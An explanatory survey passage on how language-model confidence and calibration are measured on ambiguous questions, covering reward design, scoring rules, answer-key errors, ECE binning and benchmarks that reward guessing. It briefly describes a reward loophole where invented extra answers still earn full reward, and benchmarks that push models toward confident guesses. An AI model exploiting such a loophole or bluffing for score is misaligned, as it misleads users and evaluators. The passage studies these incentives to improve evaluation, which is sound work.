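For the Jungle Book question, naming only Holloway earns a reward of 0.5, and naming both Holloway and Johansson earns 1. If the question specifies the 1967 film, Holloway alone earns 1, but adding Johansson lowers the reward to 0.5. The reward therefore encourages the model to list alternatives for ambiguous questions and to leave them out for clear ones. But a wrong extra answer to an ambiguous question doesn't lower the reward, so Holloway, Johansson and an invented third actor would also earn 1. Only the limit of five and the training on clear questions discourage wrong extra answers.

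The balance of the training data matters for the same reason. Abg-CoQA has 741 ambiguous training questions and 5,727 clear ones. Because ambiguous questions are harder to learn, Saparina and Lapata repeat them until there are three for every clear one. They use the clear questions to curb the model's tendency to list too much. A model for users who mostly ask clear questions might need a different ratio.

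Listing suits database requests particularly well. "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers. The model can write a separate query for each reading, with a line explaining the difference, since no single query can represent both. Software can also run both queries without waiting for the user to reply.

Collecting every valid answer to a question is expensive, particularly when an answer requires facts from several documents, as in HotpotQA. Most question sets list a single accepted answer, so a reward based on them counts other valid answers as mistakes. If the answer key for the Jungle Book question listed only Sterling Holloway, ordinary training would teach the model that Scarlett Johansson was wrong. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to recognise and handle ambiguity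 without human annotation of the alternative answers.

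## How much do the results depend on how answers are scored?

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and accuracy depends on which answers the scoring accepts. A different scoring rule can therefore make a model look better or worse calibrated without any change in its answers or confidence. This matters most for ambiguous questions, because researchers have to decide which of several readings an answer must fit.

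### Which answers count as correct

Researchers use three scoring rules. The any-reading rule accepts an answer that is right for at least one reading of the question. The stated-reading rule requires the answer to be right for the reading the model wrote down, and the intended-reading rule requires it to be right for the reading the user had in mind.

Suppose a model restates and answers the Jungle Book question 100 times, with 74% confidence each time. The numbers below are the same as in the running example, except that ten of the wrong answers about the 2016 film are now "Holloway".

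| Film in the restated question | Holloway | Johansson | Another name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| 2016 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Under the any-reading rule, all 64 Holloways and all 20 Johanssons are correct. Under the stated-reading rule, the ten Holloways given for the 2016 film are incorrect. Under the intended-reading rule, if we again suppose that 60% of users mean the 1967 film, each Holloway has a 60% chance of being correct and each Johansson a 40% chance, so about 46 answers are correct.

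| Rule | Accuracy | A confidence of 74% is |
|---|---|---|
| Any reading | 84% | 10 points too low |
| Stated reading | 74% | exactly right |
| Intended reading | 46% | 28 points too high |

Cole and colleagues scored the same PaLM outputs under the any-reading rule and under their stricter marking, which approximates the stated-reading rule. The table shows the ECE under each.

| Questions | Likelihood, any reading | Likelihood, stated reading | Repetition, any reading | Repetition, stated reading |
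|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.316 | 0.287 | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| SituatedQA, time | 0.223 | 0.157 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| SituatedQA, place | 0.221 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.176 |

Likelihood was underconfident here and repetition was overconfident, so the lower accuracy under the stricter rule improved likelihood's calibration and worsened repetition's. This made likelihood the better calibrated of the two on both parts of SituatedQA. Strict scoring therefore changed the ordering by ECE but not by ROC-AUC, although Cole and colleagues write that it does not affect the ordering of the results.

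The intended-reading rule can make a larger difference. Answering directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 75.6% of the AmbigQA questions right when Baan and colleagues accepted any annotated reading, and 59.1% when they picked one reading at random as the user's. An average confidence of 67% would be about 8 points too low under the first rule and 8 points too high under the second.

The scoring rule even determines whether clarification seems to help. Human rewrites of the ambiguous questions raised Gemini's accuracy by 9.6 points under the intended-reading rule but lowered it by 1.4 points under the any-reading rule. A model can answer whichever reading of an ambiguous question it knows best, but a rewrite may restrict it to a reading it doesn't know.

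The intended-reading rule is closest to what users experience, but it can be too strict. As Baan and colleagues point out, a user who gets a sensible answer to the wrong reading may notice and rephrase the question. Choosing the intended reading at random also treats rare readings as being as likely as common ones, so it probably understates how often the model would satisfy real users.

### Errors in the answer key

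All three rules depend on annotators finding the right readings and answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its stated confidence is 80%, but the answer key is missing a tenth of the model's correct answers. Its measured accuracy is then 72%, so it looks 8 points overconfident. A key that accepts wrong answers would make the same model look underconfident.

Tang and colleagues found many kinds of error in AmbigQA, including missing readings. The table gives some of their other examples.

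| Question | Problem with the annotation |
|---|---|
| When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where? | The "readings" are the two halves of one clear request |
| Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One rewrite still has three possible answers |
| When did *The Haves and the Have Nots* start? | One reading gives the dates of later episodes |
| Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six rewrites share only two answers |
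| When was the first *Texas Chainsaw Massacre* movie made? | The filming date is off by a year |

AmbigQA-HQ is a corrected set built from 96 AmbigQA questions and four new ones. Scores are much higher on it than on AmbigQA. When GPT-5.5 listed all plausible answers to a question, its F1 was 47 on AmbigQA and 68 on AmbigQA-HQ. The ranking of methods can also change. With GPT-5.4-mini, an adapted version of Hou and colleagues' clarification method scored 55 on AmbigQA, against 47 for CircleClar, but on AmbigQA-HQ it scored 64, against 74 for CircleClar.

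Better labels may not explain all of this, because the corrected set is small and contains a different selection of questions. Tang and colleagues also corrected it using the definition of a clarification that CircleClar is based on. Some of their decisions are debatable. They treat "Who has the highest number of likes on Instagram?" as clear because only one person can hold the record, although the answer depends on when someone asks. Cole and colleagues considered a similar question about the Packers and the Bears ambiguous for that reason.

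Ambiguous questions also appear in benchmarks that are supposed to be clear. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a Qwen3-4B model to flag underspecified questions, which lack the information needed to settle on a single interpretation. It flagged 15.9% of a sample from TriviaQA and 53.4% of FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the flagged questions in all four benchmarks tested.

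Huang and colleagues then had each of these two models rewrite the flagged questions for the other to answer. The table shows word overlap with the reference answers (F1) before and after rewriting.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 38.8 → 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 41.2 → 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 76.0 → 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 37.1 → 46.5 |

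These gains are an upper bound, because the model that rewrote each question was given the reference answer. The rewrites shared few words with the answers but could still have contained hints.

The estimates of how many questions are underspecified are also uncertain, because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 71% to 77% of test questions. If it wrongly flagged one clear question in six, the estimate would be about 16% even for a benchmark with no underspecified questions. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also estimated that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are underspecified, but they followed the same protocol, so their result is not independent confirmation.

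An answer key can count a reasonable answer as wrong when the question is ambiguous. One TriviaQA question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride", but these are two different pieces, the first by Mendelssohn and the second by Wagner. The key accepts only Mendelssohn, so Gemini's answer, Wagner, counted as an error. A model that was confident in that answer would look overconfident.

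### Question format and grouping

Multiple-choice questions can hide ambiguity. If the options for the Jungle Book question include Holloway but not Johansson, the list shows which film the question is about. High confidence in Holloway is then reasonable, even for a model that would split its answers between the two actors if it had to write a name. Results from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU therefore reveal little about calibration on ambiguous questions.

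For free-text answers, researchers also have to choose a confidence score and decide when two differently worded answers are the same. Cole and colleagues required an exact match, while Baan and colleagues used a language model as the judge because they found that comparing words often accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. In a small manual check, the judge was right 97% of the time.

The grouping used to calculate ECE can also change the result. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 with 99% confidence, of which 45 are right. With groups of equal width, each spanning 0.1, all 100 answers fall in the group from 0.9 to 1. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so ECE is zero. Splitting the answers by confidence into two groups of equal size separates the two levels. Each group then has a gap of 9 points between confidence and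 accuracy, so ECE is 0.09.

If a model is overconfident in every group, no gaps cancel out and the choice of grouping makes no difference. Tuned models are often overconfident in every group on multiple-choice tests, so the large losses reported there are unlikely to come from the grouping.

Errors on different types of question can also cancel out. A model that is 10 points underconfident on ambiguous questions and 10 points overconfident on clear ones could have an ECE of zero on an even mixture of the two. Reporting ECE separately for each type would reveal both errors.

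Small test sets cause the opposite problem, because chance makes even perfectly calibrated confidences look miscalibrated. Suppose a model is 50% confident in every answer and right half the time. If the questions are split into ten equal groups, the expected ECE is about 0.09 with 200 questions and about 0.04 with 1,000.

### Changing only the source of uncertainty

Studies usually compare clear and ambiguous questions from different datasets, which may also differ in topic, difficulty and answer length. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Why Don't You Know?* by writing 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several acceptable answers. The third is the single-answer question with essential context removed, so that nobody could answer it without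 more information.

They tested three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and compared how well different confidence scores ranked the responses.

| Questions | What counts as correct | Scores that did well |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | That answer | Combinations of token probability and agreement among samples |
| Several valid answers | Any of them | Token probabilities |
| One answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | The right answer if clear, a request for clarification if ambiguous | Verbalised confidence, especially in the larger models |
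| All three kinds | As above | Agreement among samples |

No score was best throughout, and agreement among samples was again a poor guide when there were several valid answers.

The results for ambiguous questions are harder to interpret because the scoring rule changed along with the source of uncertainty. The models nearly always chose a reading and answered, which counted as an error however good the answer was. A confidence score could therefore do well just by being lower for ambiguous questions. Under Cole and colleagues' any-reading rule, many of the same answers might have counted as correct, and a different confidence score might have performed best.

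### A test with known probabilities

With ordinary questions, researchers can see whether each answer was right but not how likely it was to be right. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating cases in which researchers can calculate the true probability.

In each case, a set of facts fully determines a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a company will default on its debts. The model reads a memo that leaves out some of these facts. Since Dai and colleagues chose the probabilities of all the facts, they can calculate the exact chance of default by adding up the cases that fit the memo. For one healthcare company, it is 12.3%. The other two settings are peer review and audits for hidden messages in an AI system's reports.

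They measure the KL divergence between the true probability and the model's. The healthcare company's true probability of default is 12.3%, so an estimate of 12.3% has a divergence of zero, and an estimate of 20% has a divergence of 0.021 nats. Whether the company defaulted could not show which estimate was better. Unlike ECE, KL divergence also penalizes a model that gives every company the average probability.

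One study tested eight general language models and eight specialised "decision models", with 25 solved examples for each case. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two cases. Decision models offered most of the best combinations of cost and quality.

Dai and colleagues also used the benchmark to check calibration metrics. One of these, multicalibration error, measures gaps between confidence and accuracy within subgroups. When they estimated it from sampled outcomes, even the true probabilities had an error above zero, because of the same chance variation that inflates ECE on small test sets.

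The benchmark doesn't include ambiguous questions, but the same approach could be used for them. The reading a user has in mind is also a hidden fact, and a simulation could set how many users mean each reading. Tomov and colleagues' datasets come closest, but their probabilities are estimates from Wikipedia counts.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Scoring can also affect how developers train and choose models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong scoring with no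 credit for admitting uncertainty.

They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With Holloway's 0.54 chance of being the answer the user needs, the model should answer if the target is 0.5. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points and answering is worth −0.84 on average, so it should decline.

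Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it chooses correctly whether to answer at every target. Researchers can test for this by changing the target and checking when the model answers, without asking it for a confidence score.

In the follow-up paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so the safeguard would lower their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

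Two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, also answered the same questions. By default, o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made many more errors, because it almost never declined to answer. When the prompt stated how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two. Its lower default accuracy had come partly from declining questions it could have answered correctly.

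*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a model that must write an answer gains from guessing only if it has some relevant knowledge. Scoring also affects training less directly than it affects test results. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause false statements. The experiments with the safeguard and the two smaller models show that scoring changes which system looks better, but they don't show that new benchmarks would lead developers to train more cautious models.

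When a question is ambiguous, a model needs to be given the rule for which answers count as correct, as well as the penalty for wrong ones. With a confidence target of 0.75, it should answer "Holloway" if the scorer accepts an answer for either film (a 0.90 chance of being accepted), but decline if the scorer accepts only an answer for the film the user meant (0.54). Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover cases where the user's meaning is hidden. They also note that right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification, so a model that asks which film the user means scores no better than one that names the wrong actor.

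Other researchers have started to use similar penalties. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that search documents before answering. It takes off 4 points for each error, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, in order to measure how cautious they are by default. *I-CALM* (2026) instead puts the rewards and penalties in the prompt, to get existing models to decline more often when unsure.

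Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose a different reform: reporting a calibration score beside every benchmark result. This would require only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. They also want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in a paper's methods. Their proposal is compatible with the other reform, which changes how tests reward answers, because it adds a separate measure. They recommend starting with tasks where correctness is easy to define, such as short answers and mathematics, while researchers work out how to handle open-ended responses. However, if a question is ambiguous, even a short answer needs a stated rule for what counts as correct.
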